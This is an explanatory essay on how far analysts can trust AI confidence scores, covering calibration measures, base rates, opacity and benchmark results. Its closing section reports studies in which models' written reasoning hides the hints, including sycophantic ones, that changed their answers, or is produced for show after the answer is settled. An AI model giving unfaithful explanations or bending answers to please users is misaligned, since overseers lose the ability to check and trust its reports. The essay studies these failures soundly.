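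A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to write something, which may differ from how likely that thing is to be true. If the model could describe an object as a "launcher", a "missile launcher" or a "mobile launcher", the probability is split among the three phrases, so each gets a low probability even though they all describe the same object.

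Token probabilities are less useful when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare these probabilities with the certainty that models state in words, but found that the reasoning distorted the probabilities. Once the text includes "the answer should be C", the token C is very likely to come next, however bad the argument for it was. Many users also cannot see these probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied them for only the five most probable tokens, and its o3 model supplied none.

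Training also affects these scores. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge collection of text. The lower the probability the model gives to the actual text, the larger the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty pushes the model towards calibration, meaning agreement between its probabilities and how often it is right. If scaling a group of probabilities up or down would still reduce the penalty, training is incomplete. In a second stage, developers reward the answers that people or automatic graders prefer, which can undo this calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before the second stage and less well calibrated after it. Nearly all the models that analysts use have been through both stages.

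When a model is asked to rate its certainty from 0 to 100, its reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express certainty, but not how often it is right itself. Models' habit of rounding fits this argument. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict how long people would live, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% as their certainty in 91% of answers, and models that reason at length did so in 61%. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

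Imitated certainty can still be informative. In the three models that allowed a comparison, Michael and colleagues found that stated certainty was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated certainty conveys. It describes one pattern in the models' internal activity that tracked accuracy well and another that tracked stated certainty. The two were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. Adjusting the second pattern to match the first made the stated figures much better calibrated. An analyst who can use a model only through a company's website cannot make that adjustment.

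The fourth method, counting how often repeated answers agree, needs no access to the model's workings. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Here the disagreement was a good warning that the answers were unreliable. But when they asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", every answer was 2 or 3, although the word has only one. Repeating a question can expose a guess, but it won't reveal an error that the model makes consistently.

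### How researchers measure calibration

Scores of any of these kinds are calibrated if, for every value s,

P(answer is right | score = s) = s

The statistician Philip Dawid explained the condition in 1982 with a weather forecaster. On the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Few answers share exactly the same score, so researchers usually group them into bands, compare the average score in each band with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps:

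calibration error = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average score − share right|

An experiment in mathematics gives a clear example of a large error. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis (the study of curved shapes) that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, which left 87.

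| Score band | Problems | Average score | Solved | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 90.0 |

Weighting each band's gap by its number of problems gives a calibration error of 51 percentage points. The top band has the widest gap but contains only one of the 87 problems, so it has little effect on this figure. If the scores had been accurate, the model would have solved about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Solving nine open problems is a considerable achievement, so a model can be very capable and still predict its own success badly.

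The scores were better at ranking the problems. If someone picked one solved and one unsolved problem at random, the solved one would have the higher score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems it scored at 75% or more, compared with 7% of the rest. An imagery office with more flags than its staff can check could use scores like these to decide what to look at first, as long as nobody copied them into a report as likelihoods. The model had listed only problems it scored at 50% or above, so the experiment does not show whether a score of 10% would have meant anything.

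Scores can also be well calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. If one image in 200 contains a launcher, a program that gives every image a score of 0.5% has no calibration error, but its scores cannot show which images contain one. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score, which is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better. The mathematics model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every answer a score of 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a Brier score combines several properties of the forecasts and the questions, so it can change without any change in calibration.

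### Why calibration says little about a single case

Calibration describes a collection of answers. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 flags a score of 80%, and people check them and find that 800 are right. The detector is calibrated at that score. But suppose 500 of the flags were in open desert, where 475 were right, and 500 were in forest, where only 325 were. An analyst should then estimate a 65% chance that a forest flag is right and a 95% chance that a desert flag is, even though both scored 80%.

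Large collections of human forecasts have the same weakness. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers examined about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. A government might care about exactly those subjects, and the overall figure would not reveal the bias.

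Dividing the checks into smaller groups helps only up to a point. The analyst could look at forest flags, then at forest flags in winter, then at those in winter with netting. Each group is more like the image being assessed than the last, but has fewer checked cases from which to calculate a rate. No test can establish that a score is calibrated for one image, because that image either contains a launcher or does not.

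A well-calibrated score therefore helps the analyst estimate likelihood. If the new image resembles the tested ones, a score of 80% is a reasonable starting estimate. But a detector could give 80% in both office A and office B, and the analyst couldn't tell from the score that office B had checked far more flags. To set a confidence level, the analyst needs the track record behind the score and has to judge how closely the tested cases resemble the new one. A later section covers new cases that differ from the tested ones.

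If someone has shown that a model's answers with a score of 99% are right 99 times in 100, the score indicates a sound basis, since nobody could be right that often on poor evidence. The confidence then comes from the demonstration, because an untested model can also output 99%.

### When launchers are rare

A detector's test results can also give the wrong likelihood if launchers were more common in the test than in the search. Suppose a detector raises an alert for 95% of images that contain a launcher (its sensitivity) and 2% of images that do not (its false-alarm rate). It then examines 20,000 images.

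| | Half contain a launcher | 1 in 200 contains a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a launcher | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (95% of these) | 9,500 | 95 |
| Images without a launcher | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| False alerts (2% of these) | 200 | 398 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 98% | 19% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. In the second, images without launchers are so numerous that even a small fraction of them produces four times as many alerts as the launchers do. If b is the base rate, meaning how common launchers are among the images examined, the general formula is:

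share of alerts that are right = 0.95b ÷ (0.95b + 0.02(1 − b))

Developers often test on sets in which half the images contain the target, because balanced sets need fewer images. A 98% score that is accurate on such a set would mislead anyone searching a whole province. An analyst can correct for the difference in base rate if nothing else has changed. An alert is 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5, times as likely from an image with a launcher as from one without, so it multiplies the odds by 47.5. When one image in 200 has a launcher, the odds rise from 1 to 199 to 47.5 to 199, a probability of 19%.

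The analyst needs the base rate to make this correction, but the base rate is often what the agency is trying to find out. An alert with the same detector score is right 49% of the time if one image in 50 contains a launcher, and 2% of the time if one in 2,000 does. An analyst who cannot rule out either base rate could defend a wide range of likelihoods from a single alert, and should have less confidence in whichever one goes into the report.

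If a second detector had the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but made its errors independently, an alert from both would raise the probability from 19% to 92%. If the same decoy fooled both, the second alert would add almost nothing. Buying from different companies does not guarantee independence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that leading models from six companies tended to fail on the same document-search questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical patterns. With more lenient marking it fell to 0.21, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

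The absence of an alert is more reliable when launchers are rare. In the second column, the detector misses only five launchers among more than 19,500 images without alerts, so any one of those images almost certainly contains no launcher. But it would still be false to claim that Sylvania has no launchers in the area.

### Chance and ignorance

Even a score that allows for the base rate may not show why the model is uncertain. A model should give a 50% probability that a fair coin will land heads, and as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, no extra training or information would improve on that. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A detector may also give 50% because its training data didn't include the type of launcher in the picture. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and more examples could reduce it.

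Engineers can sometimes separate the two by training several versions of a model and comparing their scores. Suppose ten versions of the launcher detector examine two pictures. One is a blurred picture of an object that could equally well be a launcher or a lorry, and the other is a sharp picture of an unfamiliar vehicle. The table gives uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

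| | Blurred object | Unfamiliar vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the ten versions | all 50% | five at 95%, five at 5% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty within each version | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Uncertainty from disagreement between versions | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

An analyst who receives only the average sees 50% for both pictures and cannot recover the last two rows from it. Studying the blurred picture longer will reveal nothing more, but a specialist who recognises the unfamiliar vehicle could move the estimate for that picture close to 0% or 100% in an afternoon. Friedman and Zeckhauser described this difference in responsiveness, and an analyst would need to mention it in the confidence statement.

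The method can miss gaps that all ten versions share because they were trained on the same pictures. If none of them had seen an inflatable decoy, all ten might score it at 95%, and the calculation would show hardly any ignorance. The line between chance and ignorance also depends on what the agency can obtain. Uncertainty from the blur counts as chance if this is the only photograph, but as ignorance if a satellite passing overhead tomorrow might resolve it. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025) argues that even separate numbers for chance and ignorance do not suit language-model agents, which can learn more over many exchanges with a user.

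*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes how a model may have the information it needs and still give different answers because the wording of the question allows them. For example, if an intercepted message includes the question "When did the convoy leave?", one reply might give the time it left its depot and another the time it crossed the border, and both could be correct. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats variation between repeated answers as a mixture of the two kinds of uncertainty. According to *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the mixture also includes randomness from the way the user prompts the model. When six of ten answers agree, the analyst should read the other four before interpreting the 60%.

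### How well current models' scores match their results

In recent tests, language models' certainty scores were informative, but most of the tests found them too high on hard questions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average stated certainty was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. Their scores were too low on easy science questions and too high on hard logic puzzles, and these errors partly cancel out in the averages. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o gave an average score of 86% and got 36% right, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 98% and got 97% right.

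The life-expectancy questions let the researchers vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each model received a person's sex and an age they had already reached, guessed the age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was close enough. The researchers calculated the true probability from US government tables.

| Guess must be within | Average stated certainty | True probability |
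|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| 20 years | 81% | 92% |

The scores changed in the right direction with the difficulty of the questions, but by too little. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people, and call it the hard-easy effect. It was much weaker in models that reason at length. Their stated certainty had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. Some of that advantage may come from memory, since about 71% of the answers from two of the reasoning models showed clear signs that the models had learned the government tables. The researchers also found the hard-easy effect in the answers without such signs. The effect matters to intelligence analysts because they are most likely to want help with the hard questions, where the scores are most inflated.

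ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Some were impossible to know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day. A model that guessed among four options and gave a score of 25% would earn a Brier score of about 0.19. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best of 15 models, at 0.103, and five did worse than the guesser. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. An agency can't assume that an updated model brings better scores.

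A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models, but one person is weak evidence of how people compare with models. The ranking also depends partly on how many answers were right, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave certainty scores that were too low on all four types of question.

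The test by Sánchez is closer to an intelligence analyst's work. It had 41 questions about invented financial documents, and a model had to find and combine facts from several files to answer each one. Every model tried each question three times with only the relevant files, and three times with the whole folder. The results for answers with scores of 90 or more show how much two leading models of mid-2026 could differ:

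| Model and files | Answers scored 90 or more | Average score | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant files only | 123 | 98.5 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole folder | 118 | 98.4 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant files only | 97 | 94.5 | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5, whole folder | 81 | 93.5 | 89% |

With only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a score of 90 or more, so its scores were little help in finding the wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's top scores were close to accurate, but when it gave scores between 80 and 89, it was right only about 65% of the time, based on 20 answers in one condition and 26 in the other. Sánchez, who works for a start-up and ran the test alone, found that the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers had scores of 80 or more, but a provisional correction reduced that share to about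 half.

Very hard exam questions produce the largest gaps between a model's stated certainty and its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI, a company that helped to create it, calculates each model's calibration error by squaring these gaps, averaging them and taking the square root. In the company's February 2026 figures, as reported in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with an error of 46. Errors in the exam's official answers may explain some of this. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that gave the true answer to such a question with high certainty would have been marked wrong.

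Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with exactly a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for answering "I don't know", so guessing raises its expected score only when that chance is above 90%.

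Newer models sometimes leave fewer questions unanswered than older ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this was true of Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on factual questions when neither could look anything up. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. For an analyst, the extra wrong answers may do more harm than the extra right ones do good, because they look the same as the right ones.

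### Forecasting

Models do better when the task itself is to produce a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The institute adjusts for this time difference but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time.

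A contest with current human forecasts gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

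In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches, but their calibration differed sharply. None beat the betting market. It is also unclear how far success on ordinary questions extends to other kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the open problems, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments often ask intelligence analysts conditional questions, such as whether Sylvania would invade if the ceasefire talks failed.

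A good forecast may also contain little new information. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The systems can receive that price with the question. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were given, and that none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system that repeats the market's 70% will look accurate and well calibrated, but an analyst who has already taken the market into account should not treat that 70% as a second source.

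## Whether opacity itself should lower confidence

If an analyst knows that a forecasting system received a betting market's price, they can avoid counting the market twice. With an opaque model, the analyst may have no way to find out what the output depends on. People disagree about whether this alone should lower confidence when the model has done well in tests. Some argue that analysts cannot vouch for a conclusion if they cannot examine the grounds for it. Others reply that everyone relies on instruments and experts they cannot examine, and that measured results justify doing so.

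### Three obstacles to following a model

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. Under this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. The same launcher detector can therefore be more opaque to an analyst than to the engineer who built it, and less opaque next month than today.

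Some models are uninterpretable, meaning nobody, even their makers, can follow how they produce their outputs. Durán and Formanek distinguish having access to the steps of a process from being able to check them all. The detector's engineers can print every number in it, but they could not work through the printout and explain why the detector flagged a certain clearing.

A company might also refuse to disclose which images it used to train its detector, or which tests the detector failed. Finally, an analyst may have the full test report but lack the time or statistical training to evaluate it.

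If an analyst can't understand a model's test report, a technically trained colleague could read it by tomorrow. If the supplier has withheld details, the agency might have to wait for its next contract to get them. If the model is uninterpretable, the agency might never understand it. A minister who reads a confidence statement that mentions only a "black box" can't tell whether waiting a day would help.

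Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, argues that opacity is largely a symptom of bad engineering, because programmers can inspect and correct well-designed software one module at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also deliberately hides details, so that programmers can use a component without studying how it works. Better engineering would help with a badly documented spreadsheet, but it would help less with the detector, because nobody wrote the detector's rules.

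### What the analyst loses

One argument for lowering confidence is that analysts cannot see what an opaque model assumes. A human photo interpreter might call a vehicle a launcher because it has eight axles, and a colleague could object that Sylvania has just bought cranes with eight axles. When a detector flags the vehicle, it gives no reason that the colleague could challenge. Under Directive 203, analysts should explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions, but they cannot identify the assumption behind the detector's output.

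Analysts also cannot see which inputs mattered, so they may count the same fact twice. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one image in 200 contains a launcher and that an alert multiplies the odds by 47.5. The clearing lies beside a missile base, which by itself would multiply the odds by ten. If the detector used only the shape of the object, the analyst should multiply by both factors, and the probability of a launcher is 70%. But the detector may also have received the coordinates, and training may have led it to flag almost anything near a base. In that case the alert adds almost no information beyond the location, and the probability is only about 5%. An analyst who does not know which inputs the detector used could defend either figure.

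The most serious loss is that the analyst may be unable to tell whether the new case resembles the tested ones in the ways that affect the model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin demonstrated this problem in 2016 by deliberately training a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier labelled animals by whether the picture contained snow.

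Researchers showed 27 graduate students ten answers from an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the picture. Eight answers were correct, and ten of the students trusted the classifier. The researchers then used LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, to show the students which parts of each picture had produced the label. Only three still trusted the classifier, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. The classifier had the same success rate that offices A and B estimated for their launcher detectors, but its rule would fail on wolves photographed without snow.

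Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, point out that a model's output may blend sources of varying reliability, and that one model's output may become another's input. An intelligence analyst given such output cannot rate each source separately, although the profession's standards call for it.

### The case for relying on a track record

The reply comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge under which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer does not have to understand the process. Durán and Formanek apply this theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They list four sources of reliability:

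- Verification and validation establish that the program calculates what it should and that its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis examines whether the results hold when the modellers change their assumptions.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses shows which methods have lasted.
- Expert knowledge guides the choices that go into building the simulation and judging its results.

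None of these sources requires anyone to follow every step of the calculation. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and compares models with microscopes. Biologists trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, trained people operate it, and other scientists can accept or reject what the operators report seeing.

Fingerprint examiners are a closer parallel, since they often cannot fully explain how they recognise a match. Researchers can test them as black boxes by giving them pairs of prints with known answers and counting the errors. In a 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. A court can learn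 from these figures that a declared match is much safer evidence than a declared mismatch, which it might never have learned from the examiners' explanations.

In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president concluded that only studies of this kind can show that a method relying on an examiner's judgment is valid. It accepted fingerprint comparison on that basis, with warnings about the error rate, but found that bite-mark comparison fell far short of the standard. Bite-mark examiners could point to the features they had compared, but there was no adequate evidence that their conclusions were accurate.

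### Testing both arguments

The bite-mark case exposes a weakness in the argument from inspection, because an analyst may understand a method completely and still not know whether it works. The spreadsheet that gives ships points for smuggling risk is fully transparent, but an analyst has little reason to be confident in a score of five if nobody has checked how many ships with that score were smuggling. Durán makes a related objection, that it is circular to justify a model's output by the internal functions that produced it. Inspection can show how the model reached an answer, but the analyst still needs an outside reason to think that its method produces correct answers.

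The argument from track records has its own weakness, which Durán illustrates with a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a common measure, meaning that in about 95% of pairs with one person from each group, it gave the higher score to the right one. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, evidence that it had not merely memorised the photographs.

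Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for concluding from anyone's face that the person was a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the network connected faces with either. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who study misleading uses of data, suggested a simpler explanation for the high score. The photographs of people without convictions came from the web, where people often choose pictures that show them smiling slightly. A network that detected smiles would do well on every test that used those photographs.

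An investigator could reach that explanation by asking where the photographs came from, without interpreting any of the network's numbers. For this reason Durán judges reliability by more than a good score. He looks for three groups of indicators: technical performance, including how developers collected data and handled errors; a connection with established knowledge and the people who have it; and scrutiny by a wider community that can debate and repeat the results. He gives them no weights and says they vary with the context.

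On this account, an uninterpretable model with open documentation deserves more trust than a secret model with the same test score, because secrecy removes most of the indicators that could make up for not understanding how the model works. An agency can partly compensate by running its own tests, as the fingerprint researchers did with the examiners, but it still could not check whether the manufacturer had trained the detector on the pictures used in the test.

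Comparisons with human experts are also limited. People have a rough idea of what confuses other people, so a court can guess that a smudged fingerprint is harder for an examiner than a clear one. A detector's users may have no such intuition about it, and it may fail on a picture that looks easy to them.

### When opacity matters most

Both sides can accept that a track record supports a new output only if the new case is like the recorded ones. Durán writes that a model may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. The president's scientific council similarly distinguished showing that a forensic method can work from showing that an examiner applied it reliably in the case before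 the court.

Office B's launcher detector shows how much this matters. Its 98 checked flags support an estimate of 80%. Suppose the analyst is unsure whether a new image is like the tested ones in the ways that affect the detector. If it is not, the analyst has no idea how often the detector is right and treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally credible, which averages 50%. The overall estimate is then

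estimate = m × 80% + (1 − m) × 50%

where m is the probability that the image is like the tested ones.

| Probability that the new image is like the tested ones | Estimate that the flag is right | Chance that the detector's success rate on such images is below 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | under 1% |
| 90% | 77% | 6% |
| 50% | 65% | 30% |
| 20% | 56% | 48% |

In the top row, seeing inside the detector would hardly change the estimate, because the analyst already knows that the record applies. Opacity is therefore no reason to lower confidence. In the third row, an expert who could see what the detector relied on might establish whether the image was a good match, and the estimate would then move from 65% to either 80% or 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of responsiveness applies here, because one obtainable fact would substantially change the analyst's estimate. If the detector is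 uninterpretable, nobody can obtain that fact by looking inside it, but the range of defensible estimates stays just as wide.

Opacity therefore lowers confidence mainly by making it harder to establish m. An analyst can estimate m without seeing inside the model by comparing the season, terrain, sensor and type of vehicle with those in the test. This comparison is easiest for routine work, such as counting lorries at the same depot every morning, and hardest for the rare events that ministers most want to hear about, such as the first deployment of a new weapon. For a judgment about whether Sylvania's leader will order an invasion, there may be no comparable cases, and then the defence based on a track record does not apply.

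### The CETaS conclusion on uninterpretable systems

A British study by Hughes and colleagues considers what this means for governments. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, carried it out for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people and ran an exercise with senior officials, which a later section describes.

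They concluded that using complex, uninterpretable systems as the sole basis for strategic decisions would significantly challenge the principles of analytical rigour, source validation and transparency in decision-making. They argued that analysts who cannot fully understand a system's limitations will struggle to communicate them and may be less willing to challenge its outputs. Ministers are short of time and expected to take confidence ratings at face value, so they will not catch what the analysts missed. Two official inquiries into the Iraq war had already stressed that decision makers need to understand how sound the evidence is.

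The conclusion allows considerable use of opaque models. Hughes and colleagues think these models may be valuable earlier in the process, for instance in sorting material, and warn that refusing to use AI could mean missing important patterns. Participants expected interpretable reporting to corroborate a model's output before it informed a high-stakes decision. Hughes and colleagues also advise that choosing a black box may add unnecessary risk where an explainable method can answer the question fully.

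The requirement for corroboration fits the analysis of track records, because strategic decisions tend to concern unusual events, for which m is low or unknown, and a source that does not pass through the model does not share its hidden assumptions. An agent who saw launchers arrive in the clearing would support the detector's alert even if nobody could explain the alert. An intercept would add less if a model from the same company had translated it. Checking by hand takes time, however, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this could cancel out the speed that made the model attractive.

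The study is evidence of what experienced officials consider acceptable, but it did not measure whether decisions go wrong more often when they rest on an opaque model alone. Hughes and colleagues think the demand for corroboration may change as people become familiar with AI. Familiarity would be a poor reason to relax that demand, because a minister can become comfortable with a model without anyone having checked more of its outputs. Some participants asked how a model could gain credibility if it suited only one very specific context and had no record of dependable outputs.

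### Whether a model's stated reasoning helps

Language models seem to offer a way around the problem of opacity, because many write out their reasoning in ordinary prose before they answer. This is called a chain of thought. If this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, an analyst can check it for weak assumptions as they would a colleague's memo.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for a model's stated reasoning to be faithful. The reasoning has to determine the answer. It has to include everything in the prompt that affected the answer. And the model has to use the reasoning, rather than going directly from the prompt to the answer. Suppose an officer adds the remark "we think this is only an exercise" above an intercepted order. The model translates an ambiguous verb as "exercise" and justifies this with a point of grammar.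 If the remark caused the choice, the explanation fails the second condition because it leaves the remark out, even if the grammar is sound.

Researchers test for such failures by planting hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 publicly downloadable models 498 multiple-choice questions, using six types of hint that pointed to an answer. Hints changed a model's answer in 10,276 cases, and Young measured how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's maker and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

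Acknowledgment also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the sycophancy hints, which appeal to a tendency to agree with the user. This is worrying for an office that tells a model what it expects to find. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers, so an analyst who receives only the final answer would usually see no mention of the hint.

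These rates cover only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, so they do not show that most explanations mislead. They are also hard to measure. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and some of the methods agreed little more often than chance on sycophancy hints. Young reviews earlier tests by other researchers that found lower rates, 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In those tests the unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so an analyst should not take length as a sign of care.

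The difficulty of the question affects how much the written reasoning contributes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find when two models had settled on an answer. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. They also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and had a second model read the reasoning so far and report whether that reasoning had reached a conclusion.

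On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the interruptions often revealed the answer near the start, well before a reader could find it in the text, and the rest of the working was for show. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's working kept pace with its internal activity. The gap between the two rates of progress was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS the gap narrowed less, from 0.435 to 0.227. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task, by inserting errors into the working and observing what follows. A model's explanation of how it identified a common lorry may therefore be worth less than its working on whether a convoy could reach the border by dawn.

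Even when the reasoning affects the answer, a reader may not be able to find the step that mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of the models' solutions to mathematics problems and counted how often they reached the original final answer. In one solution, two steps both read as doubts about earlier work, but one made no difference, while the other identified a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%.

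Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Special training helped a lot with solutions that reached a wrong answer, but much less with those that reached a right one. Human analysts might do better, but they too would be working from text in which a decisive step can look like one that contributes nothing.

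Analysts can test a model's explanation without access to the model's workings. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* describes a method in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. If the explanation for a translation rests on one word, the analyst can replace that word and run the translation again. The analyst can also delete the officer's remark about an exercise, and if the translation then becomes "attack", the stated reason was at best incomplete.

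An explanation is most useful when it points the analyst to something they can check without the model. Hughes and colleagues note that language models need to cite their sources accurately so that analysts can verify the information. Once the analyst has found the claim in the cited report, the confidence rating can rest on that report. For calculations, a model can write a short program that produces the answer, and a colleague can inspect and run it. Young notes that this works for structured problems but not for open-ended reasoning. It would be more useful for estimating a convoy's travel time than for judging a leader's intentions.

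### Interpretability in late 2026

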